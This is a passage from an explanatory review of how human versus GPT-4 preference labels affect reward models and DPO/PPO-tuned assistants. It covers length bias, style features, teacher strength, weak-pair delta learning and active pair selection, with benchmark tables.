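Cui and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as a judge and report even higher win rates. They say it judged the same 266 pairs, but the Evol-Instruct percentages can't come from 91 pairs. They fit 218, apparently the full test set. On what seems to be that full set, GPT-4 gave the assistant win rates of 57.8% on Evol-Instruct and 64.9% on UltraChat, while Claude gave it 59.6% and 73.5%. The assistant therefore also did well with a judge that had not labelled its data. Claude's preferences may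 still overlap with GPT-4's, since models often resemble each other more than they resemble people.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the students never judged UltraLM-13B before PPO, so it is unknown whether people would have seen anything like the 17-point improvement in GPT-4's judgments. The students did confirm that the tuned assistant was competitive with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It clearly won on Evol-Instruct, with 62 wins to 13 losses, while its 38 wins to 28 losses on UltraChat are compatible with a tie.

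### What happens when the prompts change

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on human labels for one kind of text and tested them on another. For summarisation, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on news articles. For advice, they used the Stanford Human Preferences data, training on an engineering forum and testing on a cooking forum. The study does not use HH or UltraFeedback. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano judged each answer against one written by a person.

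The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. "Source" means the Reddit posts or the engineering forum.

| Training | Reddit summaries | News summaries | Engineering advice | Cooking advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| SFT on source | 59.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| SFT and DPO on source | 89.9% | 58.1% | 60.7% | 61.5% |
| SFT and PPO on source | 44.3% | 59.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
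| SFT and DPO on machine-made pairs for news or cooking | 95.8% | 78.5% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Karouzos and colleagues measure transfer by the gap between win rates on familiar and unfamiliar text. By this measure, DPO transfers badly for summaries (a gap of 32 points) and very well for advice (a gap of almost zero).

The gap can be misleading, however, because it doesn't account for where the model started. DPO on Reddit summaries raised the win rate over SFT by 22 points on news and 30 points on Reddit itself, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement carried over. On cooking advice, the model did no better after training on engineers' answers than before. The gap there was small because the model had learned very little from those answers. PPO's summaries did better on news than on Reddit, partly because PPO had made the Reddit summaries worse.

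The results also depend on the model. With OLMo-3-7B, DPO after SFT on Reddit summaries changed both win rates by less than three points. Showing that one training method transfers better than another would require testing more than two models.

The machine-made pairs gave by far the best results on the unfamiliar text. Karouzos and colleagues made them by having Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write answers to prompts from the new domain. They marked each answer as chosen and the existing human-written text as rejected, without having anyone compare the two. Training on a tenth of these pairs worked nearly as well as training on all of them (the win rate on news was 77.1%, compared with 78.5%), so the gain apparently came from having some examples from the right domain.

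Training on such pairs pushes a model to write like the larger Llama and unlike the human reference. In the test, a language model then judges whether the result is better than a human reference. Training and test therefore reward nearly the same thing, so the win rates can't establish that readers would agree. The machine-made pairs also led to less varied summaries than the Reddit pairs did. Across 16 sampled summaries of each article, the score for difference in meaning, where 0 means that all are alike, was 0.24 after DPO on the Reddit pairs and 0.07 after DPO on the machine-made ones.

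A win rate can miss flaws in an answer, as one of their examples shows. A user asks whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey are there for flavour. The model trained on engineers' answers explained at length how vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, and added that it had once had such a fire itself. The judge often rated answers in this style as helpful, but under Anthropic's guide for the HH workers, the invented experience would have counted against this one.

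### Newer comparisons of HH and UltraFeedback

Two recent studies use both of the main datasets with newer models. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains on the helpful part of HH, which is human-labelled, and tests generalisation on 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback, which is machine-labelled. This can show whether tuning on crowdworkers' choices holds up on UltraFeedback's longer and more varied tasks, but not whether tuning on GPT-4's labels would satisfy the crowdworkers.

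*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) compares HH and UltraFeedback more evenly. It tunes a Qwen2.5 model and a Llama 3.1 model on each dataset with DPO and with PPO, eight combinations in all, and measures how each tuned model weighs being informative against being kind or making a good impression. The researchers expected UltraFeedback to push models towards informative answers, because GPT-4 scored its responses for truthfulness and instruction following. They expected HH to push models towards social considerations because of its harmlessness labels.

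This suits the comparison better than a single quality score, because two assistants can be equally good on average and still behave differently. The PPO half is less informative about labels, though, because it uses the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, with both datasets. A dataset's labels therefore affect the assistant only through the chosen answers used for SFT, and differences between the PPO models would mostly reflect the prompts and the style of those answers.

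The style of the answers differs greatly between the datasets, if only because UltraFeedback's answers are much longer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does not attribute a drop in a reward model's performance to any single difference between such datasets, and the same caution applies to assistants tuned on them.

### Newer human-labelled data

HH is an old dataset to use as the example of human labels. Nvidia's HelpSteer is a better match for UltraFeedback because it covers similar topics and its annotators also scored several qualities.

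Djuhera and colleagues used DPO to tune two newer models on each dataset. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks that need no judge model, so circularity can't affect the results.

| Model and measure | SFT only | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 50.1 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average | 56.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 72.5 | 73.9 | 71.6 |
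| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 68.1 | 70.2 | 75.7 |

Each model scored about one point higher on average when tuned on UltraFeedback than on HelpSteer. HelpSteer has only around 10,000 prompts, which could account for the difference. On IFEval, which is scored by a program, UltraFeedback raised Qwen's score a lot and slightly lowered Llama's. Developers therefore cannot count on the large improvement in instruction following that Ivison and colleagues saw with Llama 2.

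Nvidia's latest release, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons, four times as many as the previous version. They came from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. The tasks cover general requests, science, coding and 13 languages other than English, and 17 models wrote the answers. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science tasks and software work experience for the coding tasks. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction and wrote a short reason. They were allowed to search the internet but not to use a language model.

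Wang and colleagues criticise both older datasets. They consider HH's quality low because the models that wrote its answers were weak and its checks were limited. They think UltraFeedback improved on HH, but its labels can't be better than GPT-4's judgement, and GPT-4 picked the right answer in only 86.0% of RewardBench's pairs. They add that GPT-4 decided which answer counts as right for some of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. Tests of reward models can therefore be circular, as tests of assistants can.

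Their annotators seem to agree far more than HH's did, largely because of how the team processed the labels. Weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.89. The team kept the three judgements of each pair that agreed most, discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely, and used a version of kappa that penalises small disagreements only lightly. The filtering gives clean training data, but it also removes many of the cases in which people really do want different things. The 0.89 therefore doesn't show how often two people would agree on a fresh pair, and it can't be compared with the 63% for HH.

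Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the new data and used them to tune assistants. The reward models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench. This was about ten points above the best earlier result listed in the paper.

The new data also show that human labels vary between groups of annotators. The annotators for the general, science and coding tasks came from one company and mostly gave firm verdicts. Those for the multilingual tasks came from a different company and more often said that one answer was only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their workers differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced answers closer in quality.

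## Tests of other causes: length, style, teacher model and choice of pairs

An assistant tuned on GPT-4's labels may improve for reasons that have little to do with GPT-4's judgement. It may have learned to write longer answers or to format them in a way that judges like. The preference data may have contained better answers than the SFT data, or pairs with an unusually clear contrast. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, which lead to different predictions about human-labelled data. For example, if the improvement comes from longer answers, it should carry over only where people like long answers.

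### How much of the gain is length

If labellers choose the longer answer slightly more often, a reward model can gain accuracy by scoring long answers higher. PPO then trains the assistant to write longer answers, whether or not the extra text is useful.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this with LLaMA 7B models and three datasets. WebGPT has human labels, and Stack's labels come from users' votes on answers to technical questions. RLCD is machine-made. A language model answered instructions from HH under different hints, such as a request for unhelpful output, and the hint determined which answer counted as chosen.

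A rule that always picks the longer answer was right on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The trained reward models were right on 61.5%, 70% and 80%. Across the three datasets, the length rule achieved 44 to 50% of the reward models' advantage over guessing.

To find out how much of the reward gained in PPO came from length, the team sorted answers into groups $b$ that each spanned 20 tokens. They then compared the average reward before and after training within each group:

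$$\text{gain not due to length}=\sum_b w_b\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right),$$

where $w_b$ is the share of all answers in group $b$. Suppose that short answers score 1 and long ones score 2, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the gain not due to length is zero.

The team also ran PPO with the reward $1-|\text{length}/L-1|$ instead of a learned reward model. This reward is highest when an answer has the target length $L$ (between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset). They also had the SFT model write eight answers and picked the longest. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared the results with ordinary SFT answers to 500 prompts per dataset.

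| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT to PPO | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO with a reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO with the length target only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers, and only about 2% was not due to length. That figure is rough because PPO more than doubled the average length, so few answers from before and after training fell into the same length group. With a stronger penalty for drift, which kept the average at 120 tokens, the share not due to length was 15%. This share is higher on Stack partly because the SFT answers there were already close to the length limit.

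The length target produced about the same win rates as the learned reward models. With 500 prompts, each rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the learned reward models could have a small advantage, but evidently not a large one.

However, length alone does not explain the annotators' preferences. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the assistant trained on the length target averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Removing the penalty for drift made the length-trained assistant's answers longer but less successful on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and padding, so the assistant has to reach the target by describing things more fully. If so, training for length can also add useful content, and people may have good reason to prefer the result, but this is a guess because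 no people judged these answers.

### What changes when length is held constant

One way to remove the length bias is to discard training pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing. On Stack the accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, so the reward model had learned something besides length. Although this reward model was less accurate on the original labels, the assistant trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and won 57% of the time against the assistant trained in the ordinary way.

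Balancing didn't work everywhere. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length hardly changed (0.67 before and 0.62 after), and the assistant did worse. This may be partly because reward models learn little from most pairs. Over several passes through the training data, the score difference within each pair usually stayed near zero. When the reward model was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong.

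DPO has the same problem. It lengthened the average answer from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Human and machine labels can both produce apparent gains that are partly due to length. In Google's label swap, correcting for length removed more than half of the apparent gain over SFT on summaries, but left the models trained on human and machine labels about equal. The WebGPT results also show that length bias can arise from human labels. Maia Polo and colleagues found that judge models gave length less weight than Chatbot Arena's users did.

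People don't always prefer longer answers, though. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and PPO did not make the answers longer. Refusals are often short, so a reward model that learned to favour long answers on one dataset could do badly on harmlessness pairs for that reason alone.

### Features that predict people's choices

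Besides length, labellers may respond to features that nobody thought to check. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for such features without preparing a list in advance.

They turned both answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active features. It learned 32 features, each a recurring kind of difference between answers, with an average of four active in each pair. For each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs in which it was strong and wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and they kept the feature only if the results matched its strength in those pairs.

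The team then estimated how each feature $z_j$ affects the chance that the first answer wins, while holding length constant:

$$P(\text{first answer wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\alpha$, $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are fitted weights. The features together achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. A large part of what a reward model learns from these datasets can therefore be put into a few dozen short phrases.

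| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH | Gives direct advice instead of asking a question back | +7 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
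| Reddit | Makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The Reddit data is a later edition of Stanford Human Preferences. For the Community Alignment dataset, people chose among four answers that one model had written to express different values.

Some of these associations would mislead a model elsewhere. Movva and colleagues read examples of the preference against sustainability in Community Alignment and concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. The preference doesn't seem to be political, since three-quarters of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise sustainability when a user asks about it. Similarly, the preference against uncertainty in HH may reflect workers wanting an answer where one was possible, but a model could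 learn from it never to admit doubt.

The way the answers were written also limits which preferences a dataset can record, because annotators can't express a preference about something that is the same in both answers. In PRISM, another dataset of people's choices, the answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers had a fairly uniform style but differed in their suggestions and values. UltraFeedback drew its answers from a pool of 17 models, so the answers GPT-4 judged probably differed more in style than those Anthropic's workers judged, which came from one family of models.

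### Two human-labelled datasets with opposite preferences

HH's annotators tended to prefer answers that declined dangerous or illegal requests, but Chatbot Arena's voters disliked refusal more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues looked at Arena pairs in which this feature was strong. In many of them, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly picked the unsafe answer.

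An association like this doesn't prove that the feature caused the choice, or that it would affect a trained model. The team therefore reversed the labels on up to 1,000 Arena pairs in which the feature was strongest and retrained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. This raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. A small group of human labels had therefore made the original model prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on the other parts stayed about the same.

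The two groups of people also disagree about humour. Jokes and an informal tone helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but counted against it in HH. A reward model trained on Reddit votes would therefore transfer poorly to HH, even though humans labelled both datasets.

This gives a standard for judging machine labels. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the UltraFeedback-trained model had low accuracy on HH, but the model trained on Chatbot Arena's human votes did even worse. The low accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that training on machine labels fails to teach a model what people want.

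Preferences also differ within a dataset. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs had a win rate 48 points lower than answers in bullet points. Yet separate estimates for each annotator showed that about 18% preferred paragraphs. A reward model that learns the average will consistently be wrong for those people.

The main limitation is that Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because their method can't detect whether an answer is right. Style probably matters less for such questions. Their seven datasets also don't include UltraFeedback, so there is no matching list of features for its GPT-4 labels. The closest evidence is that other judge models gave bold text more weight than people did.

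### Imitating a stronger model

Many open assistants went through SFT on answers from GPT-3.5 and then preference training on labels from GPT-4. The second stage might improve an assistant because GPT-4 is a good judge, or only because the GPT-3.5 answers were poor, in which case SFT on better answers would have had the same effect.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) by changing the stronger model's role. They call the model that writes the SFT answers the teacher and the model that labels pairs the critic. They used the same single-turn ShareGPT prompts for all their assistants.

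For AI feedback, they trained a base model with SFT on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, they paired an answer from the teacher with one from the SFT model, had the critic choose between them, and trained with DPO on the choices. For comparison, they skipped the labelling and used SFT on the critic model's own answers to all the prompts.

When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, labels from GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude raised win rates for most base models by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat the full procedure with GPT-4's labels for every base model, and the same was true for Claude. When GPT-4 was both the teacher and the critic, its labels brought little or no improvement.

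The advantage of AI feedback disappeared when the teacher was as strong as the critic, but remained when the teacher was weaker and the base model was good enough to benefit. Llama 7B, the weakest base model, gained far less from GPT-4's labels than the others did.

The team swapped the training pairs of Llama and Mistral 7B to test whether Llama's pairs had caused its poor result. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval against OpenAI's Davinci003.

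| Model in training | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the pairs moved the win rate by 2.6 points, about one standard error, while changing the base model moved it by 23.5 points. An unimpressive result with one base model is therefore weak evidence against a preference dataset.

Choosing between answers may teach less than copying them because the result depends on how likely the model was to give each answer before training. In theory, preference training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. Suppose an SFT model gives a mediocre answer half the time and an excellent one once in a thousand. If the excellent answer's reward is higher by 0.3 and $\beta=0.1$, its probability relative to the mediocre answer rises by a factor of $e^{3}\approx20$,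 which still leaves it 25 times less likely. SFT on excellent answers doesn't have this limitation.

Sharma and colleagues simulated a similar case with 100 possible actions. The teacher's actions ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improved the student, but it sampled too few of the best actions to catch up with a model that copied the teacher.

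This explanation probably applies to some results with UltraFeedback. Cui and colleagues used PPO to tune UltraLM-13B, which had been trained on GPT-3.5 answers from UltraChat. GPT-4 then supplied the preference labels. SFT on better answers might have produced some of the 17-point gain measured with GPT-4 as the judge.

The critic judged the finished assistants with the same prompt it had used for labelling, which should have favoured AI feedback. But GPT-4 may give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, which would favour an assistant trained to copy GPT-4. These biases work in opposite directions, and without human ratings it is unclear which was larger.

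Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to choose a good answer than to write one, so the answers they choose can be better than the ones they would have written for SFT. A model like GPT-4 can write a good answer directly, sometimes at a lower cost than comparing two, because comparing means reading both.

### Learning from the difference between weak answers

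Training a model to copy answers improves it only if those answers are better than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether preference training can improve a model when none of the answers are better than its own. They removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. They then trained two Llama models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen answers or DPO on the pairs.

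| Average over eight benchmarks | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the weak chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made both models worse, as one would expect from imitating weaker answers. DPO slightly improved both using the same chosen answers, so its gain can't come from copying them.

This is possible because the DPO loss depends on the contrast between the two answers and doesn't require the model to match the chosen one. If the chosen answer is better than the rejected one in some respect, the model can keep improving in that respect even after it surpasses both.

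An artificial experiment demonstrates this. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section one raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged.

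The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows how DPO can exaggerate trivial differences between chosen and rejected answers. If the answers GPT-4 chose tend to have slightly more bold text or slightly more words than those it rejected, an assistant trained on these choices may produce answers with much more of either than any GPT-4 judged.

The team next tested general quality by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. This raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on the reversed preferences lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small enough to be doubtful alone, but the results of the two controls fit the explanation.

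The most ambitious test involved Tülu 3, an openly released assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers had collected answers to 271,000 prompts from strong models and had GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but, instead of using a judge, had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. The resulting assistant matched Tülu 3's average score on 11 benchmarks.

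In this case, always labelling the larger model's answer as the better one worked as well as using GPT-4o's detailed scores, so it is hard to credit the original result to GPT-4o's fine judgement of quality. Labels still matter, because reversing the pairs did harm, but it seems to be enough for them to be right on average about which answer is better. However, the benchmarks mostly measure skills such as mathematics and general knowledge, and people might still notice a difference in conversation.

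### Choosing which answers to compare

If the contrast within a pair matters so much, choosing pairs carefully should get more from the same labelling budget. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compares nine ways to choose them. Its team collected answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 models and had a language model score the selected answers on UltraFeedback's four qualities. They then used each method's pairs to train a reward model and, separately, an assistant with DPO, both starting from Tülu 3's SFT model.

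Two of the methods are new and look for large differences in quality. Both use a group of small networks to predict each answer's score, and the spread of the predictions measures their uncertainty. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in score. Suppose answer A has a predicted score of 2.0, give or take 0.1, B has 1.0, give or take 0.1, and C has 1.2, give or take 0.8. A could beat B by up to 1.2 and C by up to 1.7, so DeltaUCB sends A and C to the judge, although B has the lower predicted score. DRTS draws random scores from the predictions and picks the answer with the highest score in one draw and the answer with the lowest in another.

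The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. The third column is the average gain on two of the four assistant tests, GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and IFEval, whose results a program can check.

| How the pairs were chosen | Assistant, all four tests | Assistant, two checkable tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's original pairs | 3.7 | 3.2 | 29.5 |
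| Two answers at random | 4.6 | 2.6 | 27.8 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Two likely good answers (DTS) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, no judge | 13.7 | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 5.3 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 3.3 | 33.9 |

Training on pairs with a large difference in quality gave much better average scores than training on random pairs or pairs of two good answers. With the new methods, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones. This reduces only the number of labels needed, since the team still had to generate answers from all 30 models.

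The choice of tests makes this result look more impressive than it is. Most of the extra gain comes from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model. On the two tests with checkable answers, DRTS still beats random pairs by almost three points, but DeltaUCB does about as well as UltraFeedback's original pairs, and pairing the best answer with the worst gives almost no gain. Pairs with a large difference in quality probably also differ a lot in length and formatting, and DPO can exaggerate both.

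The Qwen pairs worked very well for training the assistant but poorly for training the reward model, which gained only 10 points. *ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes this to a lack of variety. Because one model wrote every chosen answer, the reward model may have learned to recognise that model's style, a problem UltraFeedback's designers had tried to prevent. The Qwen pairs also worked less well with two alternatives to DPO.

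These results seem to conflict with those of Djuhera and colleagues, who kept only the HelpSteer3 pairs with the largest differences in reward and saw benchmark scores fall. But their filtering removed prompts along with the pairs, while the newer study kept every prompt and chose among 30 answers to each. Large differences may help only if selecting for them doesn't reduce the variety of the data.

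### Which gains would carry over to human-labelled data

The accuracy a scorer gains by favouring longer answers carries over only to labellers who also tend to pick them. Suppose a scorer judges 60 of every 100 pairs by their content and gets 48 of them right. In the other 40, which are close, it always picks the longer answer. In dataset A, labellers chose the longer answer in 26 of the close pairs, so the scorer's accuracy is 74%. In dataset B, they chose it in 14, so its accuracy is 62%.

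The scorer judges content equally well on both datasets, and the 12-point drop in accuracy would be the same if people had labelled both. If a language model labelled A and people labelled B, the drop could be mistaken for a failure to learn human preferences. Testing the scorer on close pairs in which the longer answer wins half the time would give 68% accuracy on each dataset.

The effects of other style features depend just as much on the dataset. Bold headings should help a response with Chatbot Arena's voters, and a joke may help on Reddit, but neither reliably predicts what the HH workers chose. The same habit in judging refusals can raise agreement with one group of people and lower it with another.

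Gains from a stronger teacher should carry over better when people judge the finished assistant, because correct, clear answers are useful to any reader. They may not raise a reward model's accuracy on HH, because learning to write better answers doesn't teach a model to predict which of two similar replies a crowdworker picked.

Choosing pairs with a clear contrast should also help when people do the labelling, because the loss treats human and AI labels alike and people agree more often when one answer is much better. Neither study of pair selection tested this with human labellers. A team could have people label 5,000 high-contrast pairs and 5,000 random pairs from the same prompts, then ask a different group to judge the assistants trained on each set.
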